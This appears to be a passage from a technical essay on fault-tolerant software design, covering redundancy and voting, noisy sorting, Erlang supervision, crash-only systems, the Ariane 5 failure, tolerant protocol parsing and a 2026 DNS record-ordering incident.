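When p is 10%, a voter that fails 1% of the time gives a combined error of 3.7%. If the voter fails 10% of the time, the combined error is 12.2%, which is worse than using one machine without a vote.

In a long computation, each round of votes supplies the inputs to the next, so the error rate can change from round to round. Von Neumann found a threshold at ε = 1/6. Below it, the error rate settles at a stable level above ε, such as 10.7% for a voter that fails 8% of the time. At or above the threshold, the error rate drifts towards 50%, where the output carries no information about the input. If the voter fails 20% of the time, an initial error rate of 10% grows to 22%, then 27%, then 31%.

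The one-in-six limit is optimistic because it accounts only for voting. A useful machine also has to combine different signals, and their errors add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann's rigorous construction alternates computing with voting, and it requires each component to fail less than 0.73% of the time. Each extra step in the longest chain of operations roughly triples the number of components. A chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion, and he called the procedure impractical.

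He therefore proposed a second design, called multiplexing, which carries each signal on a large bundle of wires instead of one. If nearly all the wires are active, the signal means yes, and if hardly any are, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and takes the majority of each group. The shuffling keeps wires with a common origin out of the same group, where they would all carry the same mistake. If 20% of the wires are wrong, one stage reduces that to about 10%, a second to 3% and a third to 0.3%, as long as the voters work. The answer no longer depends on a single final component, so with large enough bundles the designer can make the probability of failure as small as they like.

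These figures assume that the parts fail independently. Von Neumann conceded that it would be much more realistic to let failures depend on one another. Identical copies of a faulty program, for example, fail together.

### Efficient algorithms with repetition added

The designers of merge sort assumed that comparisons are always right, so it unsurprisingly does badly when they aren't. A fairer test would let it repeat each comparison several times. Ackley tried this and found that quicksort and merge sort became competitive with bubble sort when they made each comparison six times and used the most common answer. Even with these repeats, merge sort needs at most 1,494 comparisons, a little over half of bubble sort's 2,652.

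Merge sort can do much better if it is allowed as many comparisons as bubble sort, because it can then repeat each comparison and take the majority result. If each comparison is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority of 11 attempts is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Merge sort then puts the whole deck in perfect order in more than 92% of runs, using at most 2,739 comparisons.

Longer lists contain more chances for a mistake, so each comparison needs more repeats, and the total number of comparisons grows faster than it would if they were reliable. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, proved that sorting can avoid this extra growth. Their algorithm inserts items one at a time by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where an item might belong. If later comparisons show that the item lies outside the current range, the search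 backs up to a wider one. The algorithm makes extra comparisons mainly where something seems to have gone wrong, so the total stays within a constant factor of the number needed for ordinary sorting.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) shows that when 10% of comparisons give the wrong answer, about 2.28 n log₂ n comparisons are necessary and sufficient to sort a long list of n items, compared with n log₂ n when every answer is right. For a million items, that is about 45 million comparisons instead of 20 million, while Ackley's bubble sort would need a trillion.

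Where the repeats go also matters. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout tournament in which teams play one game in the first round, best of three in the second, best of five in the third, and so on. Suppose there are 1,024 teams and the best one wins 90% of its games. With single games throughout, it wins the tournament 35% of the time. If every match is a best of three, with all three games played, it wins 75% of the time, and the tournament takes 3,069 games. Under the increasing schedule, it wins 86% of the time in 3,049 games, because the long matches come late, when few teams are left.

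### What is left of Ackley's argument

These results show that an algorithm can be both fast and robust. A small amount of deliberate redundancy works better than bubble sort's accidental redundancy, as long as the faults are independent and the designer knows about them in advance.

Ackley had anticipated the objection. He called the sixfold repetition "a cheap hack", tailored to one kind of fault, and tried another kind. This time the comparison also got stuck, repeating its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90. Quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650, and even with six repeats both were above 250. Repeating a comparison immediately is a poor defence against this fault, because one time in 16 it will still be giving the old answer on the fourth attempt. Bubble sort usually makes dozens of other comparisons before it returns to the same pair,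 and by then the comparison has probably come unstuck.

A designer who knew about the sticking could space out the repeats, but that would be another remedy for a known fault. Bubble sort coped with both faults although nobody designed it for either, and this seems to be the part of Ackley's case that survives. But if a comparison gives the same wrong answer about a pair every time, repeating it doesn't help any algorithm. Gu and Xu note that perfect sorting is then impossible, although fast algorithms can still keep every item close to its proper place if fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong.

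Bubble sort also becomes less attractive as lists grow. On 2,048 items, Beechly measured 67 seconds for bubble sort, with an average error of 707, and under 3 milliseconds for merge sort, with an average error of about 319,000. One of Beechly's own algorithms sorts very small groups by two methods and uses a third when their results differ. It took a quarter of a second and had an average error of 1,824.

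Ackley mainly criticized a habit of mind he called "Correctness and Efficiency Only". Programmers assume that the machine is perfectly reliable, so they see any redundant check as waste, and nobody measures how badly a program does when that assumption fails. This criticism doesn't depend on bubble sort, but it matters less for ordinary sorting, where the hardware almost never gets a comparison wrong, than for programs whose inputs come from people, sensors or other fallible programs.

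### Sussman's case against requiring proofs

Gerald Jay Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Building Robust Systems* (2007) that common practice in computer science actively discourages robust systems, which he defines as those that behave acceptably in more situations than their designers anticipated. Programmers learn to prove that each part meets its specification. Proofs are usually easier for specialised parts that work under narrow conditions, so the demand for proof pushes designers towards such parts, which no longer fit when conditions change.

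Sussman's example is an autopilot in an aircraft that has suffered damage its designers never imagined. No proof covers that situation, but everyone on board would want the autopilot to try to keep flying. Sussman considers proofs essential for some critical components, but he objects to forbidding the use of any method outside the conditions for which it has been proved correct.

One of his techniques is to write several procedures that solve the same problem in different ways, run them all and compare the answers. To solve an equation, one procedure might repeatedly halve an interval that contains the solution, another might follow the slope of the curve, and a third might rearrange the symbols. Von Neumann's three copies protect against random failures of the parts, but different methods can also protect against a mistake in one of the designs. The system can record every disagreement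 so programmers can find and improve the procedure that failed.

The technique works best when the system can test an answer independently, as it can here by substituting the answer back into the equation. Suppose each of the three procedures fails on 10% of problems, independently of the others. A majority vote leaves up to 2.8% of problems with a wrong answer. With a reliable test, one correct procedure is enough, and all three fail together on only 0.1% of problems. In those cases the system can report that it found no acceptable answer.

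Sussman admits the main drawback of his approach, which is that nobody can be sure a system works correctly in conditions it wasn't designed for. He wants programs to use methods outside their proven range only "on a tight leash", with other parts checking the results. This seems clearly right for the damaged aircraft, because the autopilot has no safe state and a doubtful attempt is better than none. If a payroll program receives a kind of contract it has never seen, a plausible guess may be worse than a refusal, since the office can still work out that employee's pay by hand.

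## Crash and restart in telephone switches, servers and the Ariane 5 rocket

Von Neumann's multiplexed machine overcame errors by taking majority votes among redundant parts. Jim Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, wrote that such a machine needed 20,000-fold redundancy to run 100 years between failures. Gray worked for Tandem Computers, whose machines achieved very high availability with only two of each part because they were built from modules that fail fast.

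A system that chooses the correct output by majority vote needs at least three copies of a part. If a faulty copy always stops, two copies are enough, because the one still running is correct.

Gray defines reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing on time. A machine that stops at every error may be reliable but is often unavailable. If a spare takes over within seconds, the system as a whole is available too.

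For example, a disc drive of the time ran for about 10,000 hours between failures. Suppose a computer writes everything to two drives, and a technician replaces a dead one within 24 hours. One of the drives fails about every 5,000 hours, but the data is lost only if the second drive fails during those 24 hours. The probability of that is about 0.24%, so the pair lasts about two million hours, or more than 200 years, if the failures are independent. In practice, Gray estimated that more than 2,000 Tandem systems had about 50,000 hardware faults over seven months, and that fewer than one in a thousand of those faults interrupted service.

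### Faults that vanish on a second try

A spare drive helps because two drives usually wear out at different times. Gray's records suggested that a spare copy of a program also helps, even though it contains the same bugs as the original. After excluding early faults in new products and failures of drives that had no spare, he counted 107 system failures. Administration, including operators' mistakes and maintenance, caused 42% of them, and software caused 25%. Hardware caused 18% and the environment 14%, according to Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025). Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of software, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing, which would mean several thousand bugs. They brought down a system only about once in 50 years.

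His explanation was that most bugs left in mature software are "Heisenbugs", which tend to disappear when someone looks for them. They depend on rare conditions, such as a full disc, a lost signal from a device, or two processes using the same data at the same moment. By the time the program tries again, the conditions have usually changed. "Bohrbugs" cause a failure every time, so testers find most of them before the software reaches customers.

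Gray tested this idea on the spooler, a program that queues documents for printing. Its processes worked in pairs. When one detected a fault, it stopped and its partner tried the operation again. If the partner also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. The error logs of several dozen systems contained 132 software faults, and only one was a Bohrbug. The partner ran the same code, but starting fresh a moment later was enough to avoid the fault in the other 131 cases.

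That count comes from one program and leaves out any fault that the processes didn't detect. In an IBM operating system that Gray cites, recovery routines covered about 90% of software faults and succeeded 76% of the time, so the system survived about two faults in three. Retrying would help much less often in three large open-source programs, the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. Between 72% and 87% of the faults in their bug reports didn't depend on the operating environment and would recur on every retry.

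A bug database lists each bug once and probably over-represents bugs that users can reproduce, while an error log from a mature product lists every failure, after engineers have removed most of the reproducible bugs. Restarting therefore seems to work well for well-tested software doing familiar work, but poorly for new software or unfamiliar inputs.

The spare also must not execute the same instructions at the same time as the original. Such a pair survives a hardware fault, but a software bug stops both copies. Gray preferred a spare that takes over with no memory of the unfinished work and relies on transactions, groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. If a bank's computer crashes after taking $100 from one account but before adding it to another, the system undoes the withdrawal, and the spare carries out the whole transfer from the original request.

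### Let it crash

Joe Armstrong and his colleagues at Ericsson built similar ideas into Erlang, a programming language for telephone systems that Armstrong began designing in 1986. *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003) starts from the assumption that large programs will probably always contain errors when they go into service.

An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory and interact only by sending messages, so one process can stop without corrupting another's data. When a process meets an error it can't correct, it stops, and the run-time system sends the reason to another process, which deals with the failure. In most other languages, programmers try to handle an error inside the part of the program where it occurs. The Erlang process that deals with the failure can be on a different computer. A failed computer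 can't repair itself, so another computer has to deal with hardware failures, and Armstrong wanted to use the same mechanism for software failures.

Armstrong's slogan "let it crash" applies only when the programmer doesn't know what to do. He doesn't count a missing file as an error if the programmer expected that it might be missing and decided how to handle that. His example of an error involves a program that translates instructions for a microprocessor. The specification defines the translation of "load" as 1 and "store" as 2. If the program receives "jump", it should crash, because the specification doesn't cover it. He complains that many programmers fill such gaps with "creative guess-work". If one of them guessed 2, the microprocessor would store data where it should have jumped, and the mistake might not be noticed until much later.

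Processes called supervisors each start a group of workers, monitor them and restart any that fail. A supervisor restarts only the crashed worker if the workers are independent, but stops and restarts them all if they depend on one another. It can also monitor other supervisors, so the processes form a tree.

### One crash in a supervision tree

Armstrong demonstrates this with a supervisor and three independent workers: a packet assembler, a small data store and a logger. The packet assembler receives a number, then collects pieces of text until it has that many characters. He put a deliberate bug in it:

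1. The assembler receives the number 3 and waits for three characters.
2. The text "oops" arrives, which has four. The code handles too few characters and exactly enough, but not too many, so the assembler crashes.
3. The error log records the text that arrived, the number of characters expected and the function that failed.
4. The supervisor detects the crash and starts a new assembler in its initial state. The store and the logger keep running.
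5. The new assembler receives the number 6 and the text "Ok now", and assembles the packet correctly.

The bug is still there, so another piece of text that is too long will crash the assembler again. To prevent endless restarts, Armstrong's supervisor allows only five within 1,000 seconds. If its workers crash once more in that time, the supervisor itself fails, and in a larger tree the supervisor above it has to handle the failure.

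Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a guide for programmers, gives a default limit of one restart in five seconds. It warns that limits at different levels of supervision multiply, so two levels that each allow ten restarts can restart a broken process 100 times. If a supervisor allows ten restarts per second, a process can keep crashing at that rate and filling the logs until someone intervenes.

A restart can lose data, as Armstrong's data store shows. He saved the value 1 under the name "a", then sent a request that crashed the store. The supervisor restarted the store, but its contents were gone, so he got an error when he asked for "a" again.

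Anything that must survive a crash has to be kept outside the process that may crash. Ericsson's AXD301, a large telecommunications switch, used six processes to set up each call. If the system crashed during setup, it lost the call, and the calling equipment tried again. Once the call was connected, the switch saved its details in a record of about a kilobyte and sent a copy to a second machine, which could take over if the first failed.

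### The nine nines

The AXD301 had more than a million lines of Erlang, and Armstrong looked through its trouble reports for evidence that the design worked. In one case, a process that collected performance measurements crashed because a function nearly 400 lines long had no entry for the values it received. Repeating the request would have caused the same crash. Someone turned the measurements off, and Ericsson classified the fault as minor because it didn't disturb traffic. The isolation of the process, rather than a restart, protected the calls.

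Ulf Wiger, the AXD301's chief software architect, found that restarting a failed process often worked, but when it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't help either. The switch's supervision trees were therefore mostly flat. This fits Gray's account, since one retry is usually enough to get past a Heisenbug, but a Bohrbug will recur however many times the process is restarted.

The AXD301 is best known for a claimed reliability of 99.9999999%, or "nine nines". If this means the share of time in service, it allows about 0.03 seconds of downtime a year. Armstrong's only source was a PowerPoint presentation, according to which a major customer had achieved it on an 11-node system. He reports that nobody had documented how the figure was obtained. He had also hoped to find logs of crashes, recoveries and long uninterrupted runs, but the system hadn't recorded them in a useful form.

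Ericsson delivered the first AXD301 in 1998. Even if all 11 nodes had run from then until Armstrong finished his thesis in 2003, nine nines (99.9999999% availability) would have allowed them less than two seconds of downtime in total. If one node had been down for a single minute, all 11 would have needed to run for about 170 years to average nine nines. A figure like this reflects what someone counted as downtime more than how reliable the software was. The trouble reports are better evidence, although they show only that the switch survived particular faults, not how often it failed.

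### Crashing as the only way to stop

Most programs have an orderly way to shut down as well as a way to recover from a crash. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, argue that Internet services should drop the orderly way. If a service must survive crashes anyway, an operator can always stop it by crashing it and start it by running its recovery procedure. They timed three systems in what they call a casual comparison and lost no important data:

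| System | Restart after an orderly shutdown | Restart after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8, a version of Linux | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| JBoss 3.0, a server for business applications | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

The first column includes the time needed to shut down. Orderly shutdowns exist partly because they let programs run faster the rest of the time. For example, many Unix file systems hold recent changes in memory because writing each one to disc immediately would be slow. If the computer crashes before writing them, it can lose those changes and may need a long repair. A crash-only program gives up some speed and keeps all important data in a dedicated store, such as a database, that can survive a crash.

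In return, the recovery code runs every time the program starts, so its bugs show up in ordinary use instead of in an emergency. The off switch is outside the program, so it works even if the program has frozen. In Candea and Fox's prototype, restarting one component of an application server took less than a second. When they subjected the prototype to faults, it completed 78% more requests than a version without these small restarts.

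How quickly a system recovers can matter more than how rarely it fails. Gray describes conventional systems that failed about once every two weeks and took 90 minutes to recover, which made them unavailable 0.45% of the time. A component that crashes every hour and restarts in half a second is unavailable 0.014% of the time, even though it crashes 336 times as often.

Other components must repeat any interrupted requests so that users don't notice the crashes. This is safe only if a request is idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with setting a delivery address. Repeating a credit card payment would charge the customer twice, but the server can prevent this by numbering each payment and ignoring duplicates. Repeated requests can also overload a component that has just restarted and make it fail again, so in Candea and Fox's design, different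 callers wait for different lengths of time. The design doesn't handle components that keep running but return wrong data. For those, Candea and Fox suggest separate methods, such as voting among three copies.

### Carrying on with invented values

A restart doesn't help if the cause of the crash is still present when the program restarts. In the Pine email reader, for example, a message with a specially constructed sender's name could crash the program. The message stayed in the mailbox, so Pine would crash again the next time the user opened it.

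A program written in C can write past the end of the space set aside for some text and overwrite other data. Attackers exploit such memory errors to take control of computers. A safer compiler can add checks that stop the program before the bad write. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a compiler that adds these checks but lets the program continue, discarding invalid writes and making up values for invalid reads.

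The researchers tried the new compiler on five programs with known memory errors: the email readers Pine and Mutt, the Sendmail mail server, the Apache web server and the file manager Midnight Commander. The recompiled programs resisted the known attacks and continued to serve their users. Pine, for instance, cut an overlong sender name short in its list of messages, and the user could read the rest of the mail. Apache already replaced crashed processes automatically, but under attack it handled several times as many legitimate requests when its processes didn't crash.

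The choice of invented values also matters. If the compiler always supplied zero, a program searching for some other character might never stop. Rinard and colleagues therefore had the compiler supply a changing sequence of small numbers, which would eventually include the character the program was looking for.

The danger is that the program may corrupt data without anyone noticing. If a payroll program reads past the end of its table of tax rates and receives an invented rate of zero, it will print a normal-looking payslip with no tax deducted and may save the wrong total for the year. A crash would have delayed the payslip, but an accountant may not discover the wrong total for months.

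Rinard and colleagues defend their method by arguing that servers mostly handle separate requests, so an error in one has little effect on the next. Their compiler can also log each memory error, so programmers can still find out about it. They acknowledge that programmers may take less care if errors stop causing visible trouble. Their results are good evidence that the five programs could survive these particular errors, but they don't show how often an invented value would produce a plausible wrong answer in other programs. It would be odd to accept that risk in payroll software, but it is reasonable to accept a shortened name in a list of messages if users can then read their mail.

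### Ariane 5

In keynote slides, Armstrong (2017) ranks systems by how serious their failure would be. He puts nuclear power plants, air traffic control and satellites at the top, while a failed bank or telephone system merely annoys people. He notes that engineers build and validate these systems with different technologies. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried four scientific satellites and belonged at the top of this ranking. Its guidance units nevertheless responded to errors much as Gray's modules did, by stopping and leaving the work to a spare.

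The flight, number 501, took place on 4 June 1996. Two identical guidance units measured the rocket's position and movement, one active and one in reserve. The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reconstructed what happened:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the reserve unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer. A 16-bit integer can't exceed 32,767, and the number was larger. The unit reported an error and shut down.
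2. Within 72 milliseconds, the active unit did the same, because it was running the same program on nearly the same measurements.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data.
4. The main computer responded to a deviation that hadn't occurred by swivelling the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of flight. Aerodynamic forces tore the boosters away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

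The failed calculation belonged to a function that aligned the guidance unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that they could quickly resume a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers were reluctant to change software that had worked well.

They had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they believed those values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, and no test ran the unit through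 that trajectory before launch.

The board traced the decision to shut down to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A random fault would probably have stopped one unit and left the other working. Gray had warned 11 years earlier that two copies running in lockstep "will fail in exactly the same way" when they reach a programming bug. A second copy of the same program can still help if it tries again under slightly different conditions. Tandem's spooler recovered from nearly all its faults this way, so Armstrong overstated the problem when he announced his thesis to other Erlang programmers and told them that replicating faulty software doesn't help at all. Ariane's two units, however, did not run under different conditions.

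Failure-oblivious computing would probably have saved the rocket, because nothing in flight depended on the number that overflowed. If the number had been the rocket's orientation, an invented value might have been as destructive as the diagnostic data. Restarting the guidance unit was not a realistic alternative, because a unit that shuts down in flight can't easily work out its orientation again. The board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. This is sensible when sending no data is as dangerous as sending wrong data, but the main computer must also be able to recognise poor data, and on flight 501 it couldn't distinguish an error report from a measurement.

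### When crashing is safe

The switch and the rocket give nearly opposite answers to the five questions, except the first:

| Question | Setting up a call on the AXD301 | Ariane 5's guidance unit |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system detect the error? | Yes, if the process crashes or breaks a rule that the program checks. | Yes, the processor detected the overflow. |
| Does the error spread? | Hardly, because processes share no memory. | Yes, one unnecessary calculation shut down the whole unit. |
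| Is there a safe state? | Yes, the call fails and the caller can try again. | No, the rocket can't stop in mid-air. |
| Who can repair the fault, and how fast? | A supervisor restarts the process at once, and programmers can fix the bug later. | Nobody could repair it in flight. |
| What does a wrong result cost, compared with no result? | A wrong connection may be worse than a failed call. | Either one can destroy the rocket. |

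For crash and restart to work, the second attempt must have a good chance of succeeding. If a component fails *f* times a year and the second attempt also fails with probability *q*, the service fails *fq* times a year. In Gray's spooler, *q* was 1/132, so a component that failed once a year would interrupt service about once in 132 years. For Pine's bad message and Ariane's overflow, *q* was 1, so further attempts with the same program and data would also have failed.

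A transient fault makes *q* small because it will probably be gone by the next attempt. If the fault is permanent, the backup has to differ from the original in a way that affects the fault. A second hard drive is enough when the first one wears out, but a program with a bug may need a backup with different code. Even different code might not have saved Ariane 5, because a second team working from the same specification, which omitted the new trajectory, could have made the same assumption about horizontal velocity.

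The second attempt must also finish in time. Someone loading a web page may not notice a one-second restart, but a rocket can be lost in that time. A spare that is already running can take over faster if it has an up-to-date copy of the data. But the more closely it follows the original, the more likely it is to copy the original's mistakes. Any work the first attempt left half-finished must be safe to undo or repeat.

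If the second attempt fails or takes too long, the system needs a safe state, in which some functions can keep running. The AXD301 could carry calls indefinitely without its performance measurements, and Ariane 5 could have flown without its alignment function. The rocket couldn't fly safely without guidance, but its designers made an error in either function shut down both. The board advised engineers to consider confining such errors to the task in which they occur, as Erlang does with its processes. If the guidance unit had stopped only the alignment task, it could have continued to send correct flight data.

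## Tolerant parsing on the Internet and the web

Ariane 5's main computer misread an error report from the guidance unit as flight data, even though the same project had commissioned both. Programs on the Internet receive messages from millions of others, written by people who have never met, so every program needs a policy for messages that break the rules. Jon Postel, who edited many of the early Internet standards, recommended tolerance. According to *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior".

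Tolerant parsing let programs communicate even when their programmers had read the same standard differently, as some would however explicit it was. For example, the standard requires zeros in the unused space at the end of a packet's header. A program that leaves other values there breaks the rule, but the receiver can still tell where the packet should go. If receivers rejected such packets, two universities might be unable to communicate until someone found and settled the disagreement.

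The 1980 rule covers only messages that the receiver can interpret, such as those with "technical errors where the meaning is still clear". A 1996 version added that when it is unclear how to handle faulty input, a program should discard it silently unless the specification requires an error message. Without an error message, the sender has little chance of finding out what is wrong.

### How a tolerated error becomes a rule

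Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that silent tolerance makes programs less able to work together over time. Their document is number 9413 in the RFC series, which contains the Internet's standards and related advice. To see the mechanism, suppose an imaginary standard for weather stations requires dates in the form 2026-03-07, and a popular station sends 2026-3-7:

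1. The developers of a server notice the missing zeros. The meaning is clear, so they make the server accept the date, and the station's makers never hear about the bug.
2. A second company tests its own station against that server. Its software has the same bug, but the test succeeds, so the company starts selling the station.
3. Another team writes a new server that follows the standard and rejects these dates. Customers see that their stations work with the old server but not with the new one, and they blame the new one. The team has to copy the old server's tolerance.
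4. A third station sends 7/3/2026. By now developers are used to accepting odd dates, so one server records the reading under 7 March and another under 3 July. Neither reports an error.
5. Anyone who wants to write a server now has to discover by trial and error which formats the stations send, because the standard lists only one.

At step 1, tolerance helped everyone. By step 3, the missing zeros had become part of the standard in practice, and by step 4, tolerance was causing silent failures. Engineers call a program "bug-for-bug compatible" if it reproduces other programs' mistakes so that it can work with them.

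Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. A browser opens a connection with a message that can end in a list of optional extensions, in any order. The standard allows the last extension to be empty, but some widely used servers broke off the connection when it was. Browser developers couldn't repair other people's servers, so they made sure that the last extension was never empty. Developers of new clients then had to know about the bug too.

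A protocol can settle into either of two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, a new program with a bug fails at once and its developers fix it. If most are tolerant, the faulty program works, and later programs have to tolerate it too. Suppose a developer tests a faulty program against five servers chosen at random. If 90% of servers are strict, the test will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 10% are strict, the chance is 41%, and a developer who does find one may well conclude that the server is at fault. A single strict program therefore does little to get faulty programs fixed, and it frustrates its own users.

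### Deliberate intolerance

Thomson and Schinazi's main remedy is maintenance. When developers find a gap in a specification, they should report it and help to fill it, and when they find a bug in someone else's program, they should contact its developer instead of working around it. If a workaround is unavoidable, they should document it and how they plan to remove it. Neglected protocols take a lot of work to repair. After a period of minimal maintenance of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, engineers had to find out how programs really used it before they could update the specification.

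They also recommend "virtuous intolerance", which means stopping with a fatal error when a message breaks the specification. The program should tell the sender what was wrong, so that someone can fix it. QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, has error messages of this kind, which helped developers improve their software. HTTP/2 let programs refuse a connection because its encryption was too weak, and the security of deployed software improved.

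Strictness excludes anyone who can't or won't comply. Thomson and Schinazi accept this as long as the exclusion is intentional, so developers should first measure how many existing systems a change would cut off, and give the owners of those systems time to adapt. Too much exclusion can split a protocol into versions that no longer work together, which may do more harm than the original errors. Explicit error messages can also be abused. If a server replies to every bad message without knowing who sent it, an attacker can forge the return address and direct a flood of replies at a victim, so the server may have to discard bad messages silently.

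### The defence of Postel's rule

*The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018), an earlier draft, had the file name "postel-was-wrong", but even there Thomson conceded that the principle helps programs work together. The 2023 document is milder. It accepts that software must recover from faults and resist attacks, and objects only to tolerating input that the specification doesn't cover. The Internet Architecture Board, the committee that published it, approved it, but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied as broadly as it seemed to.

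One reason to doubt strictness is that it relies on someone updating the faulty software. If the weather station's makers have gone out of business, rejecting its dates won't get the missing zeros restored, and the server just loses the readings. Thomson and Schinazi acknowledge this and limit their advice to protocols whose software people can update in reasonable time.

Tolerance is harder to judge early in a protocol's life. Thomson and Schinazi write that Postel's rule suits the early phases of a system best, because designers learn more from a working protocol than from a perfect specification. But they also warn that tolerance does the most damage in early programs, since everyone who comes later has to work with them. Both claims seem right. A dozen developers who know one another can accept a malformed message and fix its cause within days. The harm comes from leaving the tolerance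 in place after the protocol has spread beyond that group, and Postel's rule doesn't include a step for removing it.

### One broken web page under two policies

Web designers have tried both tolerant and strict parsing. HTML, the language of web pages, marks text with tags, such as `<b>` to start bold text and `</b>` to end it. Early browsers displayed pages with faulty tags as well as they could, and each browser handled the errors in its own way. In 2000 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published XHTML, a version of HTML that follows the stricter syntax of XML. An XML parser must stop normal processing at the first syntax error.

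Consider this line, in which `<p>` starts a paragraph and `<i>` starts italics:

```
<p>Take <b>two <i>tablets</b> daily</i>.</p>
```

The author ended the bold text before ending the italics that started inside it, so the two overlap. An XHTML parser requires the most recently opened tag to close first, so it stops when it reaches `</b>` instead of `</i>`. Firefox, for example, replaces the whole page with an error message that reports a mismatched tag and its line number, so a patient who wanted to know the dose can't read it.

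The HTML standard, which browser makers now maintain, instead prescribes what a browser does with this mistake:

1. At `</b>`, the browser ends both the bold text and the italics, but it remembers that the italics haven't had a closing tag of their own.
2. When it reaches the word "daily", it starts the italics again.
3. At `</i>`, it ends them.

The reader sees "two" in bold, "tablets" in bold italics and "daily" in italics, exactly as if the author had written:

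```
<p>Take <b>two <i>tablets</i></b><i> daily</i>.</p>
```

### Why tolerance won on the web

XHTML's strict parsing was never fully tried. Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, couldn't display pages labelled as XML until 2011, so most sites that adopted XHTML labelled their pages as ordinary HTML. Browsers used their tolerant parsers on these pages, so nobody noticed the errors. In 2009 the W3C announced that it would end work on XHTML 2, the planned next version.

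Even with better support, strict parsing would probably have failed on the web, because the person who sees the error usually can't fix it. A browser reports errors to a visitor, who can only leave or try another browser, whereas a proof checker reports them to the author of the proof. A browser that refused faulty pages would therefore lose users to one that displayed them.

Many pages also combine material from several sources, such as articles, advertisements and readers' comments, so a stray tag in one comment could stop a strict browser from displaying a newspaper article. If a page has 50 such pieces and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a syntax error, a strict browser will refuse the page about 40% of the time.

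The answers to the other questions mostly favour tolerance too. A browser can detect syntax errors exactly, so it could stop if stopping were useful. But the damage usually stays within one page, and an error page is safe but not useful. A page with the wrong words in italics is nearly always better than no page. Thomson and Schinazi criticise Postel's rule, but they give HTML as an example of a language whose flexibility may make it accessible to non-experts.

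The HTML standard sets public rules for handling errors, whereas early browsers guessed. If bold and italic tags overlapped, one browser might end the italics at `</b>` while another continued them to `</i>`. An author who tested the page in the first browser wouldn't know what visitors saw in the second, and the makers of a third had to work out which guess most pages depended on. Browsers that follow the same rules build the same page, and the makers of a new browser can implement those rules instead of copying their rivals' bugs.

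Agreement also matters for security. A website may filter readers' comments to remove any that contain a program. If the filter treats a malformed comment as harmless text but a browser treats it as a program, an attacker can run code in other readers' browsers. The filter and the browser can both tolerate errors without creating this vulnerability if they handle each error in the same way.

The standard still classifies overlapping tags as an error, and authors can run a checker that reports it. Visitors see the page even if the error remains. But browsers can't determine from the rules what the author meant. If "daily" should have been in ordinary type, every browser will display it incorrectly in the same way.

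Engineers reached a similar arrangement for BGP, the protocol large networks use to share which addresses they can reach. Its 2006 standard required a router that received one invalid update to reset its whole connection with the neighbour that sent it and discard every route learned from that neighbour. But routers can pass on parts of an update without checking them, so the mistake might have come from a third network. Many operators ignored the rule, and their routers treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A 2015 revision made this practice official and specified how to handle each kind of error.

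### A change of order at 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a free public service for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. On 8 January 2026, users of the service began to have trouble reaching websites because of a change that arguably broke no rule. Neuteboom gives Cloudflare's account in *What came first*.

A name can be an alias for another name. Suppose "shop" is an alias for "host7", and host7 has the address 198.51.100.1. When a computer asks for the address of shop, 1.1.1.1 returns a CNAME record with the alias and an A record with the address. It also stores both records until they expire. The alias might last an hour but the address only five minutes, so 1.1.1.1 often must look up the address again and combine it with the stored alias.

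The old code copied the alias and address records into a new list, with the alias first. To save memory, Cloudflare's programmers changed it to add the alias to the end of the list that already contained the address. The answers contained the same information, but in some of them the alias now came last.

Most programs coped. One of them, systemd-resolved, reads all the records into a set and then searches it, so the order makes no difference. But on many Linux systems, programs look up addresses with getaddrinfo, a function in the standard library glibc. It goes through the records once, from top to bottom, and keeps track of the name it is looking for:

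| | Alias first | Alias last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Look for "shop". | Look for "shop". |
| First record | "shop" is an alias for "host7", so look for "host7". | This is the address of "host7", not "shop", so ignore it. |
| Second record | This is the address of "host7", so keep it. | "shop" is an alias for "host7", so look for "host7". |
| End | One address found. | No address found. |

In the right-hand column, the function discards the address before it reads the alias that leads to it, so it treats the answer as empty. The same thing can happen if the aliases in a chain are out of order, even when they all come before the address.

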